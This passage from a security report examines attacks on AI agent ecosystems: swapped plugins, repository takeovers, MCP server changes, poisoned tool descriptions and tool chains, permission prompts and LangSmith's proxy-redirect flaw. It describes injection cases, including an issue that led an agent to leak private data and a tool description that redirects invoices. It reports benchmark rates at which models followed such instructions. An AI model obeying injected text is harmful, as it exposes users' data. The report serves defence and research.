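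To use the flaw, an attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account, and a repository with a new owner as likely routes. The attack can work even if the marketplace is honest and its reviewers are careful. AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's machine fetches the files for the pinned version.

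The user may not have to do anything for a plugin to change. Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore have replaced a harmless plugin that was already installed, and the new code would have run with the user's own access to files and company systems.

AIR's headline refers to millions of affected agents, but its explanation suggests that far fewer were open to attack. AIR says a marketplace could block the branch-name trick by accepting only repositories on hosts that refuse names shaped like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. If so, plugins hosted on GitHub were already safe from that version of the attack, though not from the one that worked on Gemini CLI. The millions seem to be people who run the affected agents, and most of them may never have installed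 a plugin that anyone could swap. The evidence also comes from exploits that AIR built for testing, and AIR says its own products protected their users. However, the central claim doesn't depend only on AIR, because Digital Matters found a public entry in the Codex change log for verifying the hashes of plugins fetched through Git.

AIR told all four vendors about the flaw in June, and their responses differed:

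| Agent | Response to the report |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix when AIR published its findings |
| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it would not patch the tool, which it was retiring |

When Digital Matters checked again on 27 September, it found no sign of a fix for Copilot. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool stated that changes to a branch did not affect pinned plugins, but AIR says it got around this protection.

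Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the vendors and no entry for the flaw in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's release notes for the fixed version list nine changes but not the fix. Anyone who used those notes to decide how soon to update would have had no reason to hurry.

### Taking over an abandoned repository

An attacker can sometimes take over a repository's address without stealing the author's account. Many registries list a skill by linking to its author's GitHub repository, and the address includes the author's account name. If the author renames or deletes the account, the old name may become available. Someone else can then register it and create a repository with different files at the old address. The registry's listing looks the same as before, perhaps with a good reputation built over years, but new users who follow the link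 get the new owner's files.

A single repository can hold many skills, so taking over a few repositories can affect many skills. Researchers linked 121 exposed skills to seven repositories. In its account of Plugin4Shell, AIR reports that takeovers hijacked 925 skills already in use and affected 134,000 agents. These are the company's own numbers, and an "affected" agent may not have run anything harmful.

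A registry can prevent this by giving users its own stored copy of the files it reviewed. Someone who takes over the old address then can't change what people install. This protects even users who don't know about pinning. But if the registry automatically fetches a fresh copy whenever the repository changes, it will fetch the new owner's files too. It should therefore accept new versions only from the original publisher, for instance by requiring a login to an account on the registry itself. A stored copy, like a pin, covers only the files in it. AIR's skill would have behaved the same way if a registry had hosted it, because the agent would still have opened the outside page.

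Pinning a hash also helps here if the installer checks it. The new owner cannot produce different files with the old hash, so the installation fails, which is inconvenient for the user but safe.

### How often MCP servers change

These cases show that a component can turn harmful after approval, but not how often components change in general. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured this for the public MCP registry. It covered every entry in August 2026, a total of 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest of which was only eleven months old.

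Only the 8,900 servers with more than one version could show a change. Kraishan compared each version with the next on the three things that the registry records: the server's description, the software packages it uses, and the address of any remote server. By this measure, 4,547 servers (51.1 percent) had changed what they advertised. That is about 21 percent of the whole registry, since most servers had published only once. These were the most common changes:

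| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A server can appear in several rows. Kraishan classes a change as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes, and 40.6 percent of the 8,900 servers had at least one silent change. The word "silent" makes most of these changes sound more alarming than they are, because every rewritten description counts, even if the publisher only fixed a typo, and rewritten descriptions make up most of the total.

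The 370 servers that moved to another host matter more for security, because an agent's data may now go to a different machine even though the server's name in the registry is the same. MCP has no way to tell users who have already approved the server. Kraishan calls this the closest visible equivalent of a "rug pull", in which a publisher gains people's trust and then turns on them.

Kraishan thinks most of the 370 changes of host were routine and does not claim that any was malicious. Companies change hosting providers, move from a test address to a permanent one, or reorganise their websites. But a takeover would leave the same record, so a change of host is a good reason to ask the user for approval again, although it is not evidence of a rug pull and does not justify accusing the publisher.

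Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes from this that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed the same day. That seems too strong, because publishers often correct a new listing within hours, and someone who installs the server a month later reviews the corrected version.

### Change, popularity and security flaws

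Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 suspicious patterns that can indicate security weaknesses. The scanner flagged 11.1 percent of the servers for at least one serious weakness, and these weaknesses are mostly mistakes by honest developers. The most common by far was accepting connections without proper authentication, which could let outsiders use the server's tools.

Such scanners raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 of the alerts by hand, 42 for each of seven kinds of weakness. For missing authentication, 30 of the 42 alerts (71 percent) were correct, which lowers the estimated share of affected servers from 9.57 to 6.83 percent. For command injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a tool's input, only 7 of the 42 alerts were correct, and the estimate fell from 1.06 to 0.18 percent. For a third serious weakness, passing a user's access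 token on to another service, it fell from 0.68 to 0.54 percent. Few servers had more than one of these weaknesses, so adding the three corrected figures gives the share of servers with at least one, roughly 7.6 percent.

This is still an estimate, because one person did all the checking and 42 alerts are a small sample. For missing authentication alone, the plausible range is 5.4 to 7.9 percent. Kraishan also found real weaknesses in 2 of 120 files that the scanner had not flagged.

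Servers with silent changes had more of these alerts. Kraishan reports an odds ratio of 2.96 for serious findings, meaning that the odds of having one were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent changes. Odds compare the number of servers that have a finding with the number that don't, so they differ from likelihood. For example, if 10 out of every 100 servers without silent changes had a serious finding, their odds would be 10 to 90. The odds for servers with silent changes would then be about 30 to 90, or 25 out of every 100 servers, which would make them two and a half times as likely to have a serious finding.

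The ratio also does not show that changing a server makes it less secure. Kraishan's preferred explanation is that developers with loose working habits both revise their listings often and make more security mistakes. Project size may also play a part, because larger projects have more code for the scanner to flag and may well change more often. The 2.96 figure does not adjust for size, and it is based on the scanner's uncorrected alerts. A registry might use silent changes to decide which servers to examine first, but a silent change is weak evidence about any one server.

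Popularity was also a weak guide. Across all the scanned servers, a project's GitHub stars had practically no correlation with its number of findings. When Kraishan compared projects of similar size and age, the odds of a serious finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But users don't choose between servers that differ only in stars. Popular projects tend to have more code, which brings more findings.

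Without those adjustments, the scanner flagged 7.5 percent of the most popular tenth of servers for a serious weakness. The rate was highest in the second-least popular tenth, at 18.6 percent, and followed no steady pattern in the groups between. Very popular servers seem somewhat safer on average, but popularity is little help in choosing among the rest, since half of all the scanned servers had one star or none. These figures also concern accidental flaws, not malicious components, which can easily become popular, as the Paperclip copies show.

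The census probably understates how much servers change, because the registry does not record tool definitions (each tool's name, description and parameters). A publisher can rewrite all of them without leaving a trace in the registry, so Kraishan recommends that the registry version them.

Kraishan looked for tool poisoning in the source code and found none. This suggests that crude, openly worded attacks are rare in the registry. However, the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it examined, and it would not detect an instruction that an attacker had disguised.

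## Unsafe tool calls from poisoned descriptions and tool combinations

An agent can do harm with unaltered tools, even if the user pins every component and checks every hash. The best-known demonstration used GitHub's own MCP server.

### Private data in a public pull request

The server lets an agent read issues (bug reports and requests), read files, and propose changes in any repository its user can access. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a stranger could use it to obtain private data. The researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Playing the attacker, they then filed an issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user can, asking for a description of the game's author drawn from the author's other repositories.

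Next, they acted as the owner and asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent listed the issues, which put the attacker's text into the prompt. It then followed the attacker's instructions, read files from the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change) in the public one, where anyone could read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. The test used a demonstration account, so no real person's data was exposed.

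The agent acted with the owner's GitHub permissions, and the attack did not rely on a bug in the server, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports. Listing issues, reading files and opening pull requests worked as designed, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server.

Willison, in a post also called *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes the combination as a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the leak. Without the stranger's issue, the agent would have had no reason to open the private files. If it had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had nothing private to disclose. If it had been unable to write anywhere public, the private data would have stayed in the owner's conversation.

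Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. Under this rule, the agent could not have opened a private repository after reading the Pacman issues. The rule also prevents a developer from having an agent compare two of her own repositories in one session. It covers only GitHub, so an agent with a mail tool could still copy a private email into a public pull request.

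GitHub (2025) later added a narrower safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This should stop some of the most damaging leaks. But the scan would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move abroad that leaked in the demonstration, because neither looks like a token.

### How tool poisoning works

In the GitHub demonstration, the agent had to fetch the attacker's text before following it. Tool poisoning doesn't need that step because every tool's description is already in the prompt.

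Suppose the bookkeeper installs a currency converter from a publisher she doesn't know. The publisher has written in the tool's description that outgoing invoices must go to a certain address for checking. When she asks the agent to email an invoice, the model may follow this rule and put the publisher's address in the recipient field. The trusted mail tool then uses her mailbox permissions to send the invoice to the publisher. Sandboxing the converter would not have helped because it never runs, and the log shows only a call to the mail tool.

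*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions. The researchers used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and 1,348 test cases, which they drafted with language models and checked by hand. Each case paired an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers added the poisoned description to the server's genuine tool list, gave the model the request, and recorded the resulting tool call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool for the harmful action, and as failed if it called the poisoned tool instead.

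The attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average across 20 model configurations. The success rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 percent, and lowest for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with reasoning turned off, at 5.1 percent. The most effective attacks changed one detail of a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7 percent of the time on average. These are probably harder for a model to detect because the rest of the call matches the request.

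More capable models were often more vulnerable to attack. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against the smallest Qwen3 model from 14.0 to 41.8 percent. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with attacks succeeding almost every time against GPT-4o. It attributes this to capable models carefully following every detail of a tool description, while weaker ones sometimes fail to carry out a complicated attack. Attacks in MCPTox that failed usually did so because the model ignored the added text, not because it recognised the danger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3 percent of cases.

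Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier test that hides them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. The instructions then succeeded at most 0.1 percent of the time. A model's score on one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle the other.

### Whether newer models resist better

The models in MCPTox are now old. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026, using 45 attack scenarios. They ran each model directly and through eleven frameworks. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the tool calls run, with a planted secret to steal and a server of their own standing in for the attacker's. Attacks succeeded 22.9 percent of the time overall, but the rate varied enormously between models:

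| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

These figures can't be compared directly with MCPTox's because the attacks and the scoring differ too much. DeepSeek-R1 is in both studies, with an attack success rate of 70.9 percent in MCPTox and 3.6 percent here, so the difference between the studies isn't evidence that models have improved.

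Comparisons within the July test are more reliable. Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model was about twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, citing the poisoned description, so it often recognised the attack. But in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

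The secret reached the researchers' server in 255 of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful. This number probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the model called a fake tool that recorded the call without sending anything.

The frameworks added little protection. None of them checked tool descriptions for instructions, and attacks succeeded 23 to 26 percent of the time in nine of the twelve set-ups. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 percent, but only because it rejects tools whose names clash, which happened to block some of the attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted, which is reasonable for a company's own server but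 not for one published by a stranger.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on tools that web pages offer to agents. Attacks that used a tool's wording to persuade the model were somewhat less effective against newer models in most cases, with the average success rate of one falling from 74 to 59 percent. Attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol still worked at least 94 percent of the time on average.

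The low rates for the best models may also understate the risk. Shaikh and Montaruli used the same scenarios for every model and based them on published techniques, which the newer models may have encountered in training. A real attacker can keep trying until something works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people did this with malicious text in material that agents read. Only 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but participants still got it to perform 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once. An attacker who finds wording that works can publish it in a tool description that thousands of agents will read.

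### Mapping the connections between tools

Agents that resist poisoned descriptions are still at risk from combinations of tools. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program called SCAN-MCP to search for dangerous combinations. They collected 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025.

One server in the study had a tool for running commands and another for writing files. The first blocked dangerous commands, but it checked only the text of the command it received. An attacker could use the second tool to write a forbidden command into a script, then use the first to run the script. A conventional code analyser would miss this because it looks for places where one function calls another, and these tools are linked only when a model uses them in sequence.

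SCAN-MCP looks for these links by building a graph. It first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then labels the points where outside data enters and the operations that could do damage, such as writing a file, contacting another machine or running a command. Next, the model checks every ordered pair of tools on the same server, which means 462 pairs for a server with 22 tools. If it judges that the first tool could produce something the second uses, such as a file, or create a condition the second needs, SCAN-MCP draws an arrow from the first to the second.

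Ordinary code then searches the graph for chains of at most four tools. Each chain must start with a tool that accepts untrusted input and end with one that could do damage, and data must pass between at least two of its tools. For each chain, the language model drafts a test that lists the calls to make and the effect to expect, and SCAN-MCP issues the test as a report. SCAN-MCP also reports flaws within single tools.

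SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31 percent) involved chains. To check their accuracy, the researchers randomly sampled 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and tried to reproduce each of the 150 reports about them in an isolated virtual machine. They confirmed 124 (83 percent), including 105 of the 130 about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains. Some of the remaining 26 may also be real, because the researchers sometimes lacked an account or service that the test required.

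These numbers do not show how common vulnerabilities are. The 27,123 reports are predictions, mostly untested, and several can describe the same defect. When the researchers grouped similar reports, the number involving chains fell to 6,848. The sample's results also can't simply be extrapolated to the full collection, because servers with 50 or more tools accounted for 31 percent of the chain reports in the collection but none of those in the sample. SCAN-MCP also misses real problems. When the researchers turned off some of its filters, they confirmed 44 more findings on the same 100 servers but had to review far more false alarms.

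The 19 confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers. If the 100 servers are typical, roughly 5 to 16 percent of servers had a chain that SCAN-MCP could find and a person could reproduce. The share with any exploitable chain may be higher. These findings don't show that attackers have used the chains.

For each of the 19, the researchers also tried to cause the same harm with only the last tool in the chain. They started from the same clean state with the same privileges and tried several kinds of input. None of these attempts worked, so testing those final tools one at a time in the same way would have revealed none of the 19 harmful effects. This doesn't prove that no input could make the last tool harmful by itself, but it is good evidence that the earlier steps mattered.

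Another chain, similar to the GitHub demonstration, used a widely used browser-control server with separate tools for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file. In the researchers' test, the agent opened an attacker's page, clicked its upload button and sent it a private file from the user's machine. The server's maintainers first considered the report out of scope. About two weeks later they changed how uploads handled file paths, and this change to one tool was enough to break the chain.

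SCAN-MCP examines one server at a time, so it would not look for a chain between the bookkeeper's mail reader and file reader if they came from different publishers.

### Skills that are harmless alone

Skills that are harmless alone can also cause harm when combined. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in a sandbox with simulated consequences.

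One experiment used 150 pairs of skills. The first skill could only look something up, such as a device or an access setting, and the second could change it. Given an ordinary task and both skills, the models made a harmful change to something they had looked up in 33.6 percent of trials on average. With only one of the skills, the rate was close to zero. This is unsurprising, because the researchers counted a trial as harmful only if the agent both found a target and acted on it, which is nearly impossible with one skill missing. The differences between models are more informative than the difference between having one skill and having both, since all the models had the same skills.

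A second experiment makes a fairer comparison. The researchers gave agents the opportunity to install a harmful skill, sometimes after another skill had reviewed it and judged it safe. The installation was possible either way. Without the review, agents went ahead in 1.1 percent of trials, and with it in 83.9 percent. Five models took part in both experiments:

| Model | Harmful change with both skills | Harmful installation after a favourable review |
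|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never made the harmful change in the first experiment but installed the harmful skill every time in the second, so its caution evidently did not carry over. It is debatable whether the reviewing skill was harmless, since a reviewer that approves something dangerous has failed at its job. But this failure would be hard to spot in advance, because the reviewing skill only gave an opinion.

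In a third experiment, agents had to decide whether to approve risky requests. They approved 15.7 percent when the surrounding text was unrelated and 34.0 percent after another skill had given advice about the request. Some models seem to have mistaken the advice for authorisation. The effect varied widely, and GPT-5.4 became slightly more cautious.

### Asking the user to approve each call

A commonly proposed defense against these risks is for the application to ask the user before each tool call. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported that servers could change their descriptions after approval, the maintainers of MCP's software development kit answered that the protection was "host-side review of tool calls", which in many applications means review by the user.

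Claude Desktop asks users to approve tool calls by default, including in the GitHub demonstration. The repository owner would have seen requests to list issues, read files in her own repositories and open a pull request in another of her repositories. Only the text of the pull request would have revealed the attack, so she could have caught it only if the application showed her that text and she read it.

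Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it matters what a permission prompt shows the user. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to put the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a prompt that describes only this last step gives the user no reason to object.

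The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them 12 requests to approve or reject, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
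| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but volunteers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best display. The summary's advantage over the plain log is uncertain because only 20 people used each display. When the danger depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the summary and the plain log.

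People are likely to miss a larger share of unsafe calls in everyday use. The volunteers spent about 20 minutes on a task in which half of the requests were unsafe, while a bookkeeper might approve hundreds of harmless calls before she sees an unsafe one. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

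Other users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any commands it contains. Because the reports cover only incidents, they don't show how often approval prevents harm.

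User approval is still useful for actions that are rare and easy to judge. If a poisoned description changes the recipient of an email, a user who sees the address may well notice. But approval works poorly as the only safeguard, particularly when each step looks acceptable and the harm comes from the sequence.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that works without human decisions. It runs outside the model, records which data went into each file, and blocks calls that would break the user's stated restrictions. With one agent, it reduced attacks that caused harm from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the agent completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. The researchers used small models and assumed that the monitor could observe everything the tools did. When the monitor's records were incomplete, the agent finished only 77 percent of legitimate tasks. The monitor also needs a restriction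 to enforce. The owner in the GitHub demonstration never told the agent to keep her private repositories private, so the monitor would have needed a default rule, such as Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session.

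## Shared prompts in the LangSmith hub that could redirect data

Permission prompts and monitors like these check an agent's tool calls, so they do nothing about a leak in the request to the model, which the software sends before the model chooses any tool. A shared prompt can cause such a leak if its settings include the address of the model service.

### What the hub shares

LangChain, the company behind a popular open-source framework for building agents, also runs LangSmith, a platform for testing and monitoring applications that use language models. In September 2023, LangChain (2023) launched a public LangSmith hub where people can upload, browse and download prompts. Visitors can run a public prompt on LangSmith's test page, the Playground, copy it into their organisation's account, or have a program download ("pull") it through LangSmith's software development kit (SDK). LangChain's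 *Manage prompts* warns that the public prompts are "user-generated and unverified" and that the company doesn't review them.

Publishers can choose the address stored with a prompt because the Playground works with any model service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. LangChain's *Connect to an OpenAI compliant model provider/proxy* gives Ollama and vLLM as examples, both of which can run models on a developer's own machine. A company might use such a model to keep confidential documents away from outside providers, but the same address setting can send those documents to a stranger's server.

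### AgentSmith

In 2024, researchers at the AI security company Noma Security found a way to abuse this setting and named the flaw AgentSmith. According to The Hacker News, the attacker creates a useful-looking agent (here, a prompt with model settings) on LangSmith. The attacker enters the address of their own proxy, a server that relays traffic, and publishes the agent on the hub.

A user who finds the agent clicks "Try It" and types a request. LangSmith sends the request to the proxy, along with any attachments and the user's OpenAI API key. The proxy can copy everything, forward the request to a real model and return the answer, so the user sees nothing unusual.

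If the bookkeeper had tried a public agent for summarising contracts, she could have received a good summary while the attacker received the contract and her key. The attacker could then have used the key to run up her company's bill and perhaps to access files the company had uploaded to OpenAI. The attacker could also have altered the answers on their way back, such as by changing a payment date in the summary. If she had copied the agent into her company's account, the copy would have included the proxy's address, so every later use would have leaked data too.

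None of this needs prompt injection, so a model that resisted every injection would not have protected her.

Noma Security reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. The Hacker News (2025) published the details on 17 June 2025 and reported a severity of 8.8 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. The flaw has no CVE number.

After the fix, custom addresses remained available, but LangSmith warned users who tried to copy an agent with a custom proxy and displayed a permanent banner on the agent's page. The Hacker News also mentions a change on LangChain's servers but does not explain what it did.

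Neither Noma Security nor LangChain found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw beyond the researchers' own demonstration, according to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that no one was attacked, since victims would have received normal answers. LangChain was better placed to check because it hosts the prompts and could search their settings for suspicious addresses, but the published accounts don't describe what it did.

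BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* quotes LangChain's statement that the flaw affected only people who "actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts". This describes the scope fairly, since private agents were safe. But nobody knowingly chose a malicious prompt, and before the fix users had little reason to check a prompt's settings for a proxy.

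### Why a shared prompt is more than text

Suppose a developer copies the sentence "tell me a joke about {topic}" from a web page into her program. The program fills in a topic and sends the result to the model she has chosen. A malicious sentence might mislead the model, but it could not change which model service receives the request.

The hub stores the same prompt as a manifest. This harmless example comes from LangChain's *Manage prompts programmatically*:

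| Field | Value | What the software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| lc | 1 | Recognises the entry as a stored LangChain object and not ordinary data |
| type | constructor | Builds a new object |
| id | langchain_core, prompts, prompt, PromptTemplate | Finds the kind of object to build, here a prompt template |
| kwargs: template | tell me a joke about {topic} | Gives the new object its wording |
| kwargs: input_variables | topic | Records which blank to fill in |

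Only the template's wording is meant for the model. The software uses the other fields to determine which program object to build and how to set it up. This step is deserialisation, the process of turning stored data back into working objects.

When a publisher includes a model, the manifest also describes an object that connects to a model service. Its settings can include the model's name, the service's address and extra headers to attach to every request. Someone who reads only the prompt's wording will miss these settings. LangChain now advises developers to treat shared prompts as "executable configuration rather than plain text". A manifest can be dangerous even if it contains no code, because it selects code already on the user's machine and sets the values it runs with.

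### Pulling a public prompt into a program

The warnings that LangChain added in 2024 were on its website, where a program that pulls prompts through the SDK would never encounter them. LangChain's maintainers addressed this route in an advisory that GitHub published on 13 May 2026, as GCVE's *GHSA-3644-Q5CJ-C5C7* (2026) records. The copy in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) explains that the SDK had not distinguished between a stranger's manifest and one from the user's own organisation. It built the objects that the manifest described, using the publisher's settings. An application was vulnerable if all of these were true:

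- It pulled a public prompt, which developers identify by its owner and name.
- The prompt came from an untrusted or compromised account, or someone had used such an account to change it.
- The application used the prompt without independently checking its contents.

The advisory has a severity score of 7.1. It describes what an attacker could do, based on how the code works, and reports no actual attacks.

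The publisher doesn't need to know or ask for the user's API key. According to LangChain's *pull_prompt*, a model object that the SDK builds from a manifest may automatically take the key from the environment, a set of values on the machine that programs can read. If the publisher has supplied the address for requests, the object may then send the key and the agent's full prompt there with each request.

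By default, however, the SDK returns only the prompt, without the stored model. To get the model, a developer has to set the include_model option, which also lets the SDK build objects from LangChain's partner packages, such as the usual connections to OpenAI and Anthropic. The simplest form of redirection therefore seems to require this option. The maintainers say the option materially increases the risk, but they don't limit the advisory to applications that use it. A stranger's prompt can also contain harmful instructions for the model, whatever the settings.

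Since version 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript and TypeScript, the SDK has blocked developers from pulling public prompts unless they set an option named dangerously_pull_public_prompt. The maintainers advise setting it only after reviewing the prompt, because an attacker can take over even a trusted publisher's account. The block is part of the SDK, so applications that use an older version don't have it.

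A developer who turns off the block should also pin the prompt to a reviewed version. The SDK keeps a copy of each prompt in memory, but by default the copy goes stale after five minutes, so a harmful edit to an unpinned prompt could reach the application quickly. Pinning keeps the address from changing, but the server at that address can still change.

### The serialisation flaw of December 2025

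LangChain had already fixed a more severe flaw in langchain-core, the framework's central package, that involved the same stored objects. Yarden Porat, a researcher at the security company Cyata, reported it on 4 December 2025, according to Paganini's *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3, higher than the score for the 2026 advisory, partly because an attack required no user action.

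LangChain uses the lc field from the table to recognise its own stored objects. Ordinary data can contain a field with the same name, so the code that saves data must escape it (mark it as plain data). LangChain's code didn't do this. An attacker could put the field into ordinary data, and when the application saved and reloaded that data, LangChain would treat it as one of its own objects and build it.

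The attacker did not need direct access to the application. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, a copy of LangChain's advisory, identifies the model's responses as the most common route. A prompt injection in a stranger's email could make the model include the field in its response, which the application might then save and reload. Under the old defaults, this could copy secrets from the environment into the reloaded data. The attacker could also make LangChain build objects with settings the attacker chose, though only from a few approved packages.

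The December flaw and the hub problem have different causes. Porat told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the December bug was in the step that saves data, not the step that loads it. The bug let plain data become an object. A hub manifest is meant to become an object, so better escaping could not make a stranger's manifest safe.

But an application loads both kinds of data with much the same code, and LangChain's December advisory listed untrusted hub manifests among the affected uses. LangChain's patch therefore made loading stricter as well. By default, the loading code now builds only objects on an approved list and no longer fills in secrets from the environment. It also blocks templates written in Jinja2, a language that can run code and is commonly used for chat templates in model files.

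LangSmith's SDK adopted the new rule on secrets in version 0.5.1. This closed one way for a manifest to obtain a key, but a model object could still obtain the key on its own. The SDK also loaded public prompts without a warning until version 0.8.0.

### Prompts from inside an organisation

The block in version 0.8.0 does not apply to prompts from an application's own organisation, which developers can pull by name alone. Someone who steals a colleague's account or a LangSmith key with write access could replace the organisation's prompt with one that redirects its data. The maintainers consider customers responsible for protecting accounts and keys, and recommend reviewing prompts as carefully as application code.

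Movable version labels can make it easy to put such a replacement into use. An application can request whichever version currently has the label "production", so that the team can update a prompt without editing the application. By default, anyone in the workspace with permission to manage labels can move the label to another version. An organisation can limit this to the prompt's owners and have LangSmith send an alert whenever someone saves a new version. Requesting a fixed version is safer, but then a developer has to edit the application for every prompt update.

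The block probably also doesn't cover a public prompt that someone has copied into the organisation's account, since the application can pull it by name like any internal prompt. If so, the stranger's settings would get past the SDK's check, and the organisation would be relying on whoever copied the prompt to have read the website's warning.

### A supported feature with an unsafe default

LangChain's maintainers describe custom addresses and headers as supported features, and removing them would have been a poor solution. Developers who run their own models need to enter an address, and teams benefit from storing it with the prompt. Software also can't reliably identify dishonest owners from their addresses.

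This is a good defence of the feature, but a weaker defence of how it handled public prompts. Someone who downloads a stranger's prompt usually wants the wording and already has a model service to use it with. LangSmith could have ignored the publisher's address by default, or asked the user before sending anything to it, while keeping the feature for people who had entered an address themselves. Either change would have inconvenienced few users and prevented the attack that Noma Security demonstrated.

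LangChain also had early notice of the risk. Noma Security reported the website's version of the problem in October 2024, and LangChain named hub manifests as a possible source of untrusted data in a December 2025 advisory. LangChain announced a default block in the SDK about 18 months after the website's warnings. The case for putting safe defaults first seems stronger, and LangChain has largely accepted it by adopting the block.

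*Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) quotes Thomas Richards of the security company Black Duck, who expects malicious uploads to remain possible until such hubs vet and approve what they publish. Part of this vetting would be fairly easy, because a program can find every manifest that contains a custom address and pass it to a reviewer. Judging whether a prompt's wording is malicious is much harder.

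LangChain's block is also rather broad. It stops all public prompts, even those that contain only wording, so everyone who pulls from the public hub has to turn it off. Some will probably do so without reviewing anything, especially as LangChain's how-to guide on pulling public prompts doesn't mention the new option. A default that loaded the wording but refused the publisher's model settings might protect more people, because they would seldom need to override it.

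## Community models with altered chat templates

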